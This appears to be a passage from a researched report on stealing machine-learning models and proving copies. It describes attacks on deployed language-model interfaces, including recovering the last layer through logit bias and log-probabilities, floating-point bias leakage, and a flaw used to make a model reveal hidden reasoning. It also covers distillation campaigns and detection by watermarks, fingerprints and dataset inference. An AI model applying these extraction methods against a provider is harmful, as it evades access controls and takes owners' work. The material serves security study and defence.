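| (3, 2) | 3, 2, 5, 4 |

The third row of scores is three times the first plus twice the second, and every later answer will be a combination of the same two rows. The attacker can count how many answers are independent without seeing a hidden vector. This number is the rank of the table of scores, and here it equals the width, two. The rank cannot exceed the width, and with enough varied prompts the two are normally equal.

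The answers also reveal the last layer itself, up to a linear transformation. If G is any invertible h × h matrix, a model with last layer WG and hidden vectors G⁻¹v gives the same scores as one with last layer W and hidden vectors v. The attacker can find WG for some unknown G, but cannot determine G from the scores alone.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) turned this into an attack on commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. Computers round their results, so no answer is an exact combination of others, and the researchers looked for the point at which new answers added nothing beyond rounding noise. Their estimate was within one of the true width on five of six open models. For GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768 because the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

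The researchers knew of no commercial service that returned the scores for all tokens. But OpenAI's interface returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers add a number to any token's score (a feature called logit bias). Adding the same large number to four tokens lifted them into the top five, alongside the token that was already most likely. The attacker could then subtract that number from the four tokens' log-probabilities to find the gaps between all five original scores. Repeating this for the rest of the vocabulary, four tokens at a time, let the attacker reconstruct the full list.

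OpenAI gave permission for the tests and confirmed the widths:

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | not published | $200 | about $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | not published | $800 | about $8,000 (estimate) |

Carlini and colleagues did not extract the last layers of the two GPT-3.5 models, and they deleted what they had taken from the others.

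The layer is a small part of a model, with about 131 million parameters in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, or 2% of the total. It cannot answer a prompt on its own, because it needs the hidden vector that all the other layers produce. So if a language model had memorised a patient's record, someone who held only its last layer could not prompt it for the record. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the layer, but they had shown that it was possible to take exact parameters from a deployed language model.

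### What providers changed

Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. The researchers' proposed defences included preventing customers from using logit bias and seeing log-probabilities in the same query, since having both makes the attack about ten times cheaper.

Published accounts of what providers currently offer differ. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes an OpenAI interface that allows logit bias and returns the log-probability of the most likely token. In April 2026, *What do your logits know?* reported that Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models exposed the top 20 scores. Three months later, *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues,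 2026) reported that most commercial providers showed a score only for the chosen token and no longer allowed logit bias. The papers may be describing different models or interfaces from the same companies. In a real case, the relevant settings are those of the particular model on the dates it was queried.

Ellis and colleagues also tested how well the stricter interface protects a model. They sampled the same unusual prompts repeatedly until many prompts had produced the same set of tokens, then estimated the rank from those tokens' log-probabilities. Across 32 open models, the estimated width was off by 23% on average and exactly right in four cases. They also estimated the number of layers and the total number of parameters by timing the responses, with errors of around 50% for models above three billion parameters. The attack typically consumed 400 billion tokens, which would cost $40,000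 even at ten cents per million. It gives approximate information about the model's size but doesn't recover any of its weights.

Hiding the probabilities but keeping logit bias is not a complete defence either. An attacker can measure the gap between two tokens' scores by raising one token's bias until the model picks it. In exact arithmetic this never reveals the scores' overall level, because adding the same number to all of them changes no choice. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, noticed that computers round large numbers more coarsely than small ones, so the level does affect some choices between tokens with nearly equal scores. They used this to recover the complete last layer of a small model, a 512 × 64 matrix, up to a linear transformation. In their tests, a provider could stop this leak by subtracting the highest score from all the scores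 before adding the bias.

### What remains out of reach

None of these methods recovers the layers below the last one in a large commercial language model. Carlini and colleagues give several reasons why the ReLU attacks do not work on these models. Language models take tokens as input, so an attacker cannot change an input by a tiny amount to measure a slope. They use units other than ReLUs, and components such as attention that the attacks cannot handle. They are also orders of magnitude larger than any network extracted so far, and their outputs have limited precision. In 2024 the researchers saw no obvious way to recover more than a single layer.

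Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, argues that part of the obstacle is a lack of information, which a cleverer algorithm would not fix. In a toy model, the hidden vectors had 64 entries, but the inputs varied in only eight directions. The next layer down had 32 units with 64 weights each, or 2,048 weights in all. Of these, 1,792 degrees of freedom concerned directions that no input used, so Khilar could change them without altering any output, and no number of queries could reveal them. This does not prove the same about real language models, whose inputs may use far more of the network. It also does not protect the owner from every kind of copying, since a copier does not need weights that never affect an answer.

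If a suspect language model has the same weights as the original in every layer, those weights are much more likely to have come from a leaked file or an insider than from queries. Someone who had only query access and now runs a capable imitation most probably trained it on the original's answers.

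## Training a copy on a model's answers

A copier can train on a model's answers without knowing what is inside it, so the method works even on models far too large for anyone to recover their parameters. The clinic with the 20,000 queries used this method. Machine-learning engineers call this training distillation, whether or not the model's owner has agreed to it.

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into four stages: acquiring queries, sending them to the original model, training the copy and evaluating it. The training set consists of the queries, each paired with the original's answer. These pairs contain nothing about the original's weights or layout, so the copy can have a different design and be much smaller.

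### What the copy learns to match

When the original returns probabilities, training usually minimises the cross-entropy between the two models' answers,

L = −Σᵢ Σₖ Oₖ(xᵢ) ln Cₖ(xᵢ),

where Oₖ(xᵢ) is the probability that the original gives to class k for input xᵢ, and Cₖ(xᵢ) is the copy's. Take the 70-year-old whose chance of readmission the hospital's model put at 23%. If the copy's estimate is c, this patient adds −0.23 ln c − 0.77 ln(1 − c) to the loss. That comes to 0.69 if the copy guesses 50% and 0.73 if it guesses 5%. It reaches its lowest value, 0.54, at exactly 23%, so training pulls the copy towards the original's own figure.

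If the hospital instead returns only the label "not readmitted", the patient's contribution to the loss becomes −ln(1 − c), which keeps falling as c approaches zero. Training therefore pushes the copy towards certainty that this patient will not be readmitted, and only similar patients labelled "readmitted" counteract this. The copier can still succeed but needs more queries, as *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) confirms for extraction in general.

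For a language model that returns text, the copier treats every token of the answer as the correct next token:

L = −Σₜ ln C(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where x is the prompt and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the original's answer. Suppose the answer is "Readmission is unlikely", with one token per word, and the copy would have given those words probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. The loss is −ln(0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1), or 3.2, and most of it comes from "unlikely". Training makes that word more probable in that position.

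The text of an answer doesn't show how close the original model came to choosing a different word, so each word is more like a label than a probability. But an answer may contain hundreds of words, and the copy learns from all of them.

### Where the queries come from

The clinic could use data from its own patients, who resemble the people the hospital's model was built for. Most copiers don't have such similar data. According to *D-ADD* (2025), they typically have little or no access to the original's training data and have to use substitutes. Some early attackers started with a few real images and altered them slightly to make more. This helped them find where the original's answer changed, which is useful for fooling it, but their copies were much less accurate than those made by other methods.

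Public data is often good enough for querying the original model. To copy an image classifier, a copier can send it photographs from a general collection downloaded online. A copier with no suitable data can instead train a second network, called a generator, to produce the queries. *D-ADD* describes generators trained to produce inputs on which the original is very confident, or on which the original and the copy disagree most.

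Attacks that generate their own queries cost far more because they need more queries. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) contrasts an attack with public images, which needs thousands of queries, with two well-known generator attacks, which need millions. At the $1 to $10 per thousand that De Cristofaro reported, a million queries cost $1,000 to $10,000. One advantage of using invented patients is that the clinic would not be giving anyone's medical details to the hospital.

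Text is easier to obtain. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) lists queries that researchers have used, including random words, Wikipedia passages, prompts for a particular task and questions about a specialist field. A copier can also start with a few seed questions and expand them with templates and follow-up questions. QEDKS, one of the attacks that Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested, does this.

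### How active learning picks queries

Some queries are more useful for training the copy than others. Suppose the first version of the clinic's copy gives one patient a 2% chance of readmission and another 51%. The hospital's answer about the 2% patient will probably confirm what the copy already predicts, while its answer about the 51% patient will shift the copy's prediction up or down.

Active learning means using the model in training to choose the examples it will learn from next. The copier trains the copy on the answers collected so far, scores the remaining candidates by how unsure the copy is about them, buys answers for the highest scorers, and trains again. A common measure of uncertainty is entropy. For a yes-or-no question, it is −c ln c − (1 − c) ln(1 − c), where c is the copy's probability of "yes". It is 0.10 for the 2% patient and 0.69 for the 51% patient. *Let Them Steal*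 (2026) credits Chandrasekaran and co-authors with formally connecting active learning to model extraction in 2020.

Uncertainty alone can be a poor guide for choosing queries, because the copy may be unsure about fifty nearly identical patients, or about one so unusual that no similar patient will ever appear. In *JUDGESTEALER*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) copied a language model's ability to grade other models' answers. To address both problems, they preferred candidates that were far in meaning from those already sent and excluded the most isolated tenth of the pool. They also looked for cases that exposed the copy's biases as a grader, such as raising an answer's score because it had become longer.

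Active learning improved the copy modestly. When the researchers used random selection instead, the share of comparisons that the copy got right fell from 78.3% to 74.0% on one set of questions and from 77.1% to 75.8% on another. A copier who skips active learning may therefore lose little, at least on this task, so an investigator can't rule out copying because the queries look ordinary and unselected.

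### Knockoff Nets

Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz showed in 2019 that someone can copy an image classifier without knowing its design, its training data or even what its classes mean. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), an independent test of their attack, Knockoff Nets, describes the procedure. The copier takes photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, sends them to the original classifier, and gets a full list of class probabilities for each. The copier then trains a network on the photographs and the probabilities.

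The original models included classifiers for bird species, indoor scenes and diabetic eye disease, according to *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021). Given a photograph of a teapot, a bird classifier still has to assign probabilities that add up to 100% across its species, even though none of them is correct. Those probabilities reveal something about which shapes and colours it associates with which bird.

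The independent test, on five complex originals, confirmed that the attack worked, even when the copy had a different architecture. But it worked well only when both networks had been pre-trained, meaning that each had already learned from a large general collection of images before its developers adapted it. The copy used the original's answers to learn how to sort visual features it could already recognize into the original's categories. The attack also worked better with the original's full list of probabilities, which a commercial service may not supply.

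Later researchers have combined the attack with selective querying. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses a version that adapts its choice of queries according to a reward based on the copy's loss.

### Two experiments on language models

Liu, Zhao and colleagues compared six ways of copying a language model under the same conditions. The original was the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, and the copy started as the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The copier saw only text and had 1,000 queries, drawn from or built on a mixture of real chat requests, mathematics problems and general-knowledge questions. The researchers measured the copy's average accuracy on six standard tests. They also measured its fidelity by scoring how closely its free-text answers resembled the original's, with 1 meaning identical.

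| Attack | What the copy trains on | Accuracy | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | The original's complete answers | 61.10% | 0.337 |
| Model Leeching | Only the answer itself, cut out of the text | 61.05% | 0.073 |
| QEDKS | Complete answers to expanded questions | 59.10% | 0.349 |
| GAD | Complete answers, plus a second network that tries to tell the copy's from the original's | 55.80% | 0.148 |

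SeqKD is the plain method with the loss function given above. Model Leeching matches SeqKD's accuracy almost exactly, but its copy writes nothing like the original. Liu, Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because the copy never trains on the original's full wording. For an assessor, this means a suspect model may have learned from the original's answers even if it doesn't sound like the original.

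More elaborate training did not reliably produce a better copy. GAD scored highest on grade-school mathematics, at 86.05%, but had the worst average, and its copy was very repetitive. More queries did not reliably help either. When the researchers went from 100 queries to 10,000, SeqKD's accuracy stayed about the same, but the similarity and quality of its text fell sharply at 10,000. Model Leeching's accuracy dropped between 1,000 and 10,000 queries. The number of queries in a log is therefore a poor measure of the copy's quality.

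The 8-billion-parameter model could already follow instructions and solve problems before the first query, just as the pre-trained image networks could already process images. An accuracy of 61% after copying therefore partly reflects abilities that did not come from the original.

Sun and colleagues attacked two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to copy a single skill, judging other models' answers. Developers often use a strong language model for this, which is cheaper than paying people to do it. The copies were far smaller, with one to two billion parameters, and the attacks used from about 300 to about 2,000 queries.

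To save queries, the researchers asked the original only for scores from 1 to 10. If it scored three answers to the same question 8, 5 and 3, they could work out all three pairwise comparisons and the complete ranking without asking again. They had first found that comparisons worked out from scores matched a judge's direct comparisons 88.7% of the time on average across the judges they studied. They also softened the scores before training, so that an 8 counted as mostly 8 with a little 7 and 9. This made 7 count as a smaller mistake than 2, whereas training on the bare score would treat them as equally wrong.

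The results for the larger of their two copies were as follows.

| Original | Question set | Same score | Within one point | Same verdict on two answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Alpaca | 38% | 59% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT4All | 36% | 61% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Alpaca | 38% | 60% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT4All | 45% | 67% | 81% |

The copy agreed with the original on the better of two answers about four times in five, which makes it useful to someone who wants to train another model cheaply. But it reproduced the original's scores poorly, matching them exactly less than half the time. The special method was not always necessary. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the Alpaca questions, random queries with ordinary training gave 79% agreement on comparisons, slightly more than the 76% in the table.

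If each query and its answer totaled 1,000 tokens and the service charged $10 per million tokens, 2,000 queries would cost $20.

### What copies well

A narrow skill can be copied well because a few thousand queries can cover most of it. For example, a grader chooses between two answers, and a readmission model turns a few facts into a probability. Tone and layout also transfer if the copier keeps the complete answers, since every answer is an example of them.

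Broad competence is harder to copy, because the copy learns about the original only from its answers to the questions it was asked. If none of the 20,000 descriptions was of a child, the clinic's copy will be unreliable on children unless the clinic has its own data on them. Sun and colleagues also found that larger copies generally got closer to the original, although the improvement in pairwise comparisons slowed once the copy had four billion parameters.

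A copy of a language model can also do better than the original, as the copy of the hospital's model did in the example of the 100 patients. *Let Them Steal* cites work by Xu and co-authors (2022) in which copies outperformed the original on some benchmarks, so better performance doesn't rule out that a model is a copy.

A copy learns less from a model's final answers than from the reasoning behind them. Many language models now write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and some providers show customers only a summary of it. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained smaller models on either the exact reasoning or summaries, using coding and defensive security tasks, and that those trained on the exact reasoning did better. OpenAI has an interest in this result because it sells the models in question. But the result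 fits how training on text works, since the full reasoning gives the copy many more intermediate steps to imitate.

Sources disagree about whether a copy keeps the original's refusals. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues that illicit copies are unlikely to retain safeguards such as those that stop people from using AI to develop bioweapons. But *Let Them Steal* reports that Liang and co-authors (2024) copied a model in a way that preserved both its capabilities and its safety properties. Both can be true, because a copier who includes dangerous requests among the queries will collect refusals and can train on them, while one who only wants a programming assistant has no reason to include such requests.

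### The campaigns that Anthropic reported

In 2026 the subject became a diplomatic issue as well as a research topic. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February. Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions.

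| Company | Exchanges | What the operators were after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, interpreting images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents |

MiniMax accounts for about four fifths of the total. DeepSeek, probably the best known of the three, accounts for about 1%. At the price and length assumed above, 16 million exchanges would cost $160,000. The real cost was probably higher, because long coding sessions use many more tokens than assumed in this estimate.

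Some of this was not copying as the two formulas define it. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric so that the scores could be used to train another model. A model trained this way learns to write answers that Claude would score highly, without having to imitate Claude's own writing. Anthropic also says that operators used Claude to generate tens of thousands of practice tasks. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to reconstruct, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, and Moonshot later also tried to obtain Claude's reasoning.

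Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. The operators bought it through resellers who ran large networks of accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. (Those customers may have a privacy complaint of their own, since a reseller that passes on their requests is in a position to read them.)

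Anthropic says it identified the companies "with high confidence" from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. It says it matched some of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It also says it detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. This evidence is specific, but outsiders cannot check it because the logs are Anthropic's.

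Other American companies made similar complaints around the same time. Google reported one campaign of more than 100,000 requests against its Gemini model, and OpenAI accused DeepSeek in a memo to Congress, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. In April, ASIS International reported that a White House memo had described the copying as deliberate and industrial in scale.

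### Six companies named by US agencies

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the cyber defence agency CISA and the FBI published a cybersecurity advisory on Chinese companies' distillation of American models. They added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named. They put the total at billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation.

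The agencies go further than Anthropic did, calling distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, and that Z.AI had collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out what the copied data would have cost.

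Some details in the agencies' account are inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek drew on several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. These include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out only in the second half of 2025, and R1 had been released early that year. Perhaps the agencies meant later versions of V3 and got the period wrong. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which anyone can download free from OpenAI. They also say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and check its own software, but that is a customer using a product, even if MiniMax was not supposed to have it.

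The campaigns may still have happened, and the companies' own reports support much of the story. But the advisory's lists are not enough to establish which model learned from which.

### OpenAI's account of a campaign for hidden reasoning

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, dated 30 September, describes a campaign to extract the reasoning that OpenAI hides from customers. The operators used a flaw, which OpenAI has since fixed, to get the model to repeat this reasoning in a form they could read. OpenAI noticed low-level activity at the beginning of July. On 24 and 25 July it saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the same pattern, and by 28 July, when it says it stopped the campaign, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. These figures come from *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026).

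The campaign was far smaller than the one Anthropic attributed to MiniMax. But OpenAI's own experiment indicates that exact reasoning is more useful to a copier than summaries are. If so, comparing the campaigns by volume will understate how useful this one was to the copier.

OpenAI said that people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the activity, but that it was unclear whether all of it was connected. Johnson points out that OpenAI published no technical evidence for the attribution. OpenAI told him it was withholding further information for security reasons. He had asked Moonshot for comment.

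### Theft or ordinary practice

The accused companies have said little. When TechInformed reported on Anthropic's accusations in February, none of the three had replied publicly. The Chinese government has given the fullest answer. On 9 September, a commerce ministry spokesperson called the American allegations groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique commonly used worldwide, and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models on a large scale. It also accused the United States of double standards and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms.

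The two sides hardly disagree about the technique itself. Anthropic calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" and says AI companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. The three agencies also accept that it is legitimate. Fortune (2026) describes the dispute as being about where standard industry practice becomes theft.

Anthropic's complaint is about permission. It objects to the false accounts, the breach of its terms and the use of Claude from places where it doesn't sell it. The ministry compares this with American companies distilling Chinese models, but the Chinese models it mentions are openly available, which weakens the comparison. Someone who downloads an open model and trains on its answers has not evaded any restriction on access, though the licence may still set conditions. But breaking a supplier's terms is not automatically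 theft, and the agencies' repeated use of the word "malicious" does not address the ministry's denial of any legal basis.

In July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that preventing distillation was ultimately "a technical question", according to Semafor.

### What the accounts say was taken

These accounts describe harm to the companies and, in the American versions, to national security. They say the operators took skill at coding, reasoning, grading and using tools. Neither Anthropic's report nor the agencies' lists of copied capabilities mention anyone's personal records. Johnson, citing security experts at Google and elsewhere, writes that floods of prompts help Chinese companies copy "model capabilities and training data", but he describes no case in which anyone recovered such data.

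OpenAI wrote that the operators did not break its encryption, compromise a database or "gain direct access to stored user conversations". If that is right, the operators did not collect customers' chat histories. The statement doesn't cover what the model may have memorised from its training data, which only a test of the answers or of the copy could show.

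## Showing that a suspect model is a copy

Some months after the 20,000 queries, the clinic starts selling its own readmission predictions. The hospital knows from its logs that the clinic could have trained a copy, but the clinic might instead have built its model from its own patients' records. The hospital has to compare the two models to find out.

### Agreement needs a baseline

The hospital runs both models on 1,000 patients whose outcomes it knows, and the models agree on 920. This is weak evidence of copying, because most patients are easy to predict. Models that other teams trained for the same task on their own records agree with the hospital's model on about 900 of these patients. The suspect is only two points above that baseline, and with 1,000 patients, chance alone can move the figure by about 1.7 points either way. The unrelated models will also differ among themselves. If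 their agreement with the hospital's model ranges from 87% to 93%, the suspect's 92% is within the range expected without copying.

The patients that the hospital's own model got wrong are more informative. Say it was right about 900 of the 1,000. Two very different suspects could both agree with it on 920:

| | Agreement where the original is right (900 patients) | Agreement where the original is wrong (100 patients) | Total |
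|---|---|---|---|
| Typical unrelated model | 850 | 50 | 90% |
| Suspect A | 865 | 55 | 92% |
| Suspect B | 828 | 92 | 92% |

Suspect A looks like the unrelated models but is slightly more accurate. Even unrelated models share half of the original's mistakes, because some patients' outcomes are unpredictable and any good model gets them wrong. Suspect B agrees with the original 92% of the time, whether the original is right or wrong. A model would behave like that if it had learned from the original's answers instead of from what happened to patients.

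A model that predicts hospital readmission has only two possible answers, so if it and a suspect model are both wrong about a patient, they must have given the same answer. A shared mistake is stronger evidence of copying if the models are bird classifiers that choose among 200 species and both pick the same wrong one.

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Queries, Representation & Detection*, turned this idea into a test for image classifiers. They sent the suspect 100 images that the original had misclassified, counted the shared mistakes, and used unrelated models to set the threshold. This check did about as well as much more elaborate methods. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught every leaked model that the thief had only trained a little further. It caught 78% of copies trained on the original's probabilities, but only 46% of copies trained on its labels. A negative result is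 therefore weak evidence that a suspect wasn't copied from labels, and the test would still wrongly accuse one innocent competitor in twenty.

The unrelated models used for comparison should have had the same advantages as the suspect, such as starting from the same public pre-trained model. Many developers share a starting point, and this could produce shared mistakes without any copying.

### What published experiments leave out

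Published figures on how well copies match their originals are hard to use as a benchmark. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, examined 47 papers about copying image classifiers and found no measure of success that all of them reported. The most common was accuracy, which means little without the original's accuracy for comparison. Many papers left out fidelity. Few stated exactly what the attacker knew, and some that did then tested something else. In 29 papers, it was not clear whether the copy had started from a pre-trained model, so readers could not judge how much of its skill came from the original's answers. In some, the attacker's supposedly unrelated images overlapped with the original's training data. The largest group of papers that could fairly be compared with one another contained at most 11.

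They recommend that researchers state in advance what data, outputs, architecture and pre-trained models the attacker has, and how many queries the attacker may send. Researchers should also check whether the attacker's data overlaps with the original model's. They should report accuracy and fidelity together on an unaltered test set, compare the attack with earlier ones under the same conditions, and test what each part of the attack contributes. Afterwards they should try the attack on real services and against defences, publish failures as well as code, and disclose vulnerabilities responsibly.

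An assessor could ask an expert witness to follow most of these recommendations. But the recommended baselines are earlier attacks, so an expert who followed all of them could still report 92% agreement without mentioning that unrelated models reach 90%.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a secret habit that an owner gives a model in order to recognise copies of it later. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, describe a well-known scheme for image classifiers:

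1. The owner picks images unlike anything the model normally sees and gives each a random wrong label.
2. The owner trains the model until it returns those labels.
3. The owner deposits a sealed, timestamped record of the model, the images and their labels.
4. If a suspect turns up, a judge sends it the images and counts the matches.

With ten possible labels, an unrelated model should match about 10 images in 100 by luck. With only two, as in the hospital's yes-or-no model, it could match around 50 in 100.

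The judge has to decide how many matches are enough to call a model a copy. If the threshold is the highest score among unrelated models, another unrelated model may well exceed it. If it is the lowest score among known copies, a thief who weakens the watermark slightly will escape detection. Liu, Zhang and colleagues consider an average over both groups the most sensible choice. In one of their experiments, the highest score among unrelated models was 10%, the lowest among copies was 48%, and the average was 29%.

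A copier who sends only ordinary queries may never send anything similar to the watermark's secret images. Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021), in *Dataset Inference*, point out that watermarks therefore do not always survive copying, and that adding one reduces the model's accuracy. Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, cite work in which attackers removed every kind of watermark tested without making the model much less useful.

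To detect copies trained on a model's answers, its owner can mark those answers. The model might slightly favour words from a secret list, so that a model trained on its text picks up the same preference. Suppose unmarked models choose listed words half the time and a suspect chooses them 550 times in 1,000. If each choice were independent, the standard deviation would be √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 15.8. The suspect's count would be 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and an unmarked model would score that high in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tests. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) describes a mark in the answers, despite its name, and also calculates a p-value that limits the rate of false accusations.

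Getting the mark into the copy is harder. Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested that method and two others on copies made in several ways, and none of the marks survived consistently. Antidistillation fingerprinting often left no signal. With a method called Radioactivity, copies trained on marked answers sometimes scored lower than copies trained on unmarked ones. Rewriting the answers before training weakened Radioactivity further but also damaged the copy. When the copier translated the answers into French and back, the copy's accuracy fell from 58% to 49%, and its similarity to the original fell from 0.38 to 0.09.

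*The Shape of Ownership* (2026) reports better results from marking the way a model organises its answers on a chosen subject. The owner can check for the mark by asking ordinary questions. The method recognised the marked model in all 57 combinations of model and condition tested and flagged none of the unmarked models, but the test included too few unmarked models to rule out rare false alarms.

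### Fingerprints

Fingerprinting leaves the model unchanged. The owner searches for unusual inputs to which the model gives distinctive answers, then checks whether the suspect model gives the same answers.

In *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026) start with a multiple-choice question that the original model answers with, say, B. They pick an answer to which the original assigns a very low probability, say D, and use a program to try odd strings of text in front of the question until the original switches to D. The owner keeps 20 such prompts secret and later counts how often the suspect model gives the switched answer.

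For a version of Llama 3, models derived from the original gave the switched answer to 45% of the prompts on average, and unrelated models to 29%. Out of 20 prompts, that is about nine switched answers compared with six. If the prompts were independent, an unrelated model with that average would still give nine or more about 9% of the time, so with a gap this small, 20 prompts would not be enough to show that a suspect model is a copy. For a version of Qwen3, the gap was much wider, at 68% compared with 10%.

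Most of these suspects contained the original's own weights, perhaps after further training. Wu, Bai and colleagues also tested a copy that had learned only from the original's answers. They trained a Llama 2 model on 2,472 of a Mistral model's answers to ordinary multiple-choice questions, which raised its agreement with the Mistral model from 49% to 68%. The fingerprint's AUC, the probability that the copy scores higher than an unrelated model, rose from 0.31 before the training to 0.88 after it, where 0.5 is chance level. Three rival fingerprints did no better than chance on the same copy.

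A test on one copy of one model is weak evidence, and Liu, Zhao and colleagues had less success with another fingerprint, DuFFin. It identified copies made by QEDKS, the attack that expands seed questions, but was unreliable for copies trained in the simplest way on the original model's answers.

*From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, November 2026) includes a baseline in the fingerprint itself. The method calculates how probable each word of the suspect's answers is according to the original and three unrelated public models, then tests whether the suspect is closer to the original. At a 3% false-alarm rate, it caught between 54% and 100% of suspects, depending on the original. All of those suspects ran on the original's weights in some form, so the result is more useful for detecting a leaked file than a copy made by querying.

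Further training can weaken a fingerprint, especially if the copier learns the secret prompts. In one experiment by Wu, Bai and colleagues, an attacker who knew half of the prompts could train the suspect model to stop giving the switched answers to them, but this did not reliably remove the switched answers to the other half.

### A dishonest accuser

An accuser can also falsely claim that an independent model is a copy. Image classifiers that different people train for the same task tend to misclassify the same adversarial examples. Liu, Zhang and colleagues showed that an accuser can make a set of these examples, register it as a watermark or fingerprint, and then use it to "match" a competitor's independent model. A timestamp does not expose the fraud, because the accuser can prepare the set before the competitor's model exists. The false claims passed the averaged threshold for all six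 schemes the researchers tested, including in a claim against Amazon's face-analysis service. Making the images took less than 20 minutes. *FIT-Print* (2025) demonstrates similar fraud against other fingerprints and proposes a design that resists it.

A judge can guard against this by running the accuser's inputs through independent models that the accuser has never seen. If those models also match, a match on these inputs is not evidence of copying. For some schemes, the judge could also choose the inputs.

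### Dataset inference

Dataset inference looks for signs of the owner's training data in the suspect. Maini and colleagues start from the idea that a classifier holds slightly more firmly to its answers on examples from its training set than to its answers on fresh ones. If copying passes on this firmness, the owner can test for it:

1. The owner takes some training examples and some fresh ones, and adds more and more random noise to each until the owner's model changes its answer. Repeating this in 30 random directions gives 30 distances per example.
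2. The owner trains a small second model to tell training examples from fresh ones by these distances.
3. The owner measures the same distances on the suspect, scores them with the second model, and runs a statistical test on the difference between the two groups' average scores.

The verdict is either "stolen" or "inconclusive", so the test never clears anyone.

A linear model shows where the difference comes from. Suppose each record has an outcome y of +1 or −1 and, besides its useful features, D features of pure noise, each with variance σ². Training adds y times the record's features to the weights. When the model later scores that record, the score includes the square of each noise feature, which adds Dσ² on average to the margin by which the model gets the answer right. For a fresh record, the noise adds nothing on average. Noise from the other training records can hide this difference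 for any one record, but it averages out over many records.

In an experiment on images in ten classes, Maini and colleagues revealed only ten training images and got p-values of about 10⁻⁴ for copies made by querying. The p-value for an unrelated model was 0.68. With 100 classes, the p-values for such copies were about 0.1, which is inconclusive, so the owner had to reveal more images.

Szyller and colleagues objected that the unrelated model in that design had trained on the same images that served as the "fresh" ones, which made it easy to clear. They split a set of training images in half and trained the owner's model on one half and an innocent model on the other. Dataset inference flagged the innocent model as stolen, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁸, and revealing more images strengthened the false accusation. A hospital with similar patients to the owner's might face the same accusation.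 The test also flags models trained independently on the same data, as Liu, Zhang and colleagues note, so two companies that bought the same records could each use it to wrongly accuse the other of theft.

A real thief can also evade the test. Szyller and colleagues trained a model on the stolen data itself while teaching it to resist small changes to its inputs. The test was inconclusive, but the model lost 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy.

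The test also exposes private data, because the owner has to send training records to whoever runs the suspect model. The hospital would have to give the clinic its patients' details to prove that the clinic had copied a formula. Cryptography could hide the records, but the clinic would have to install the software for it.

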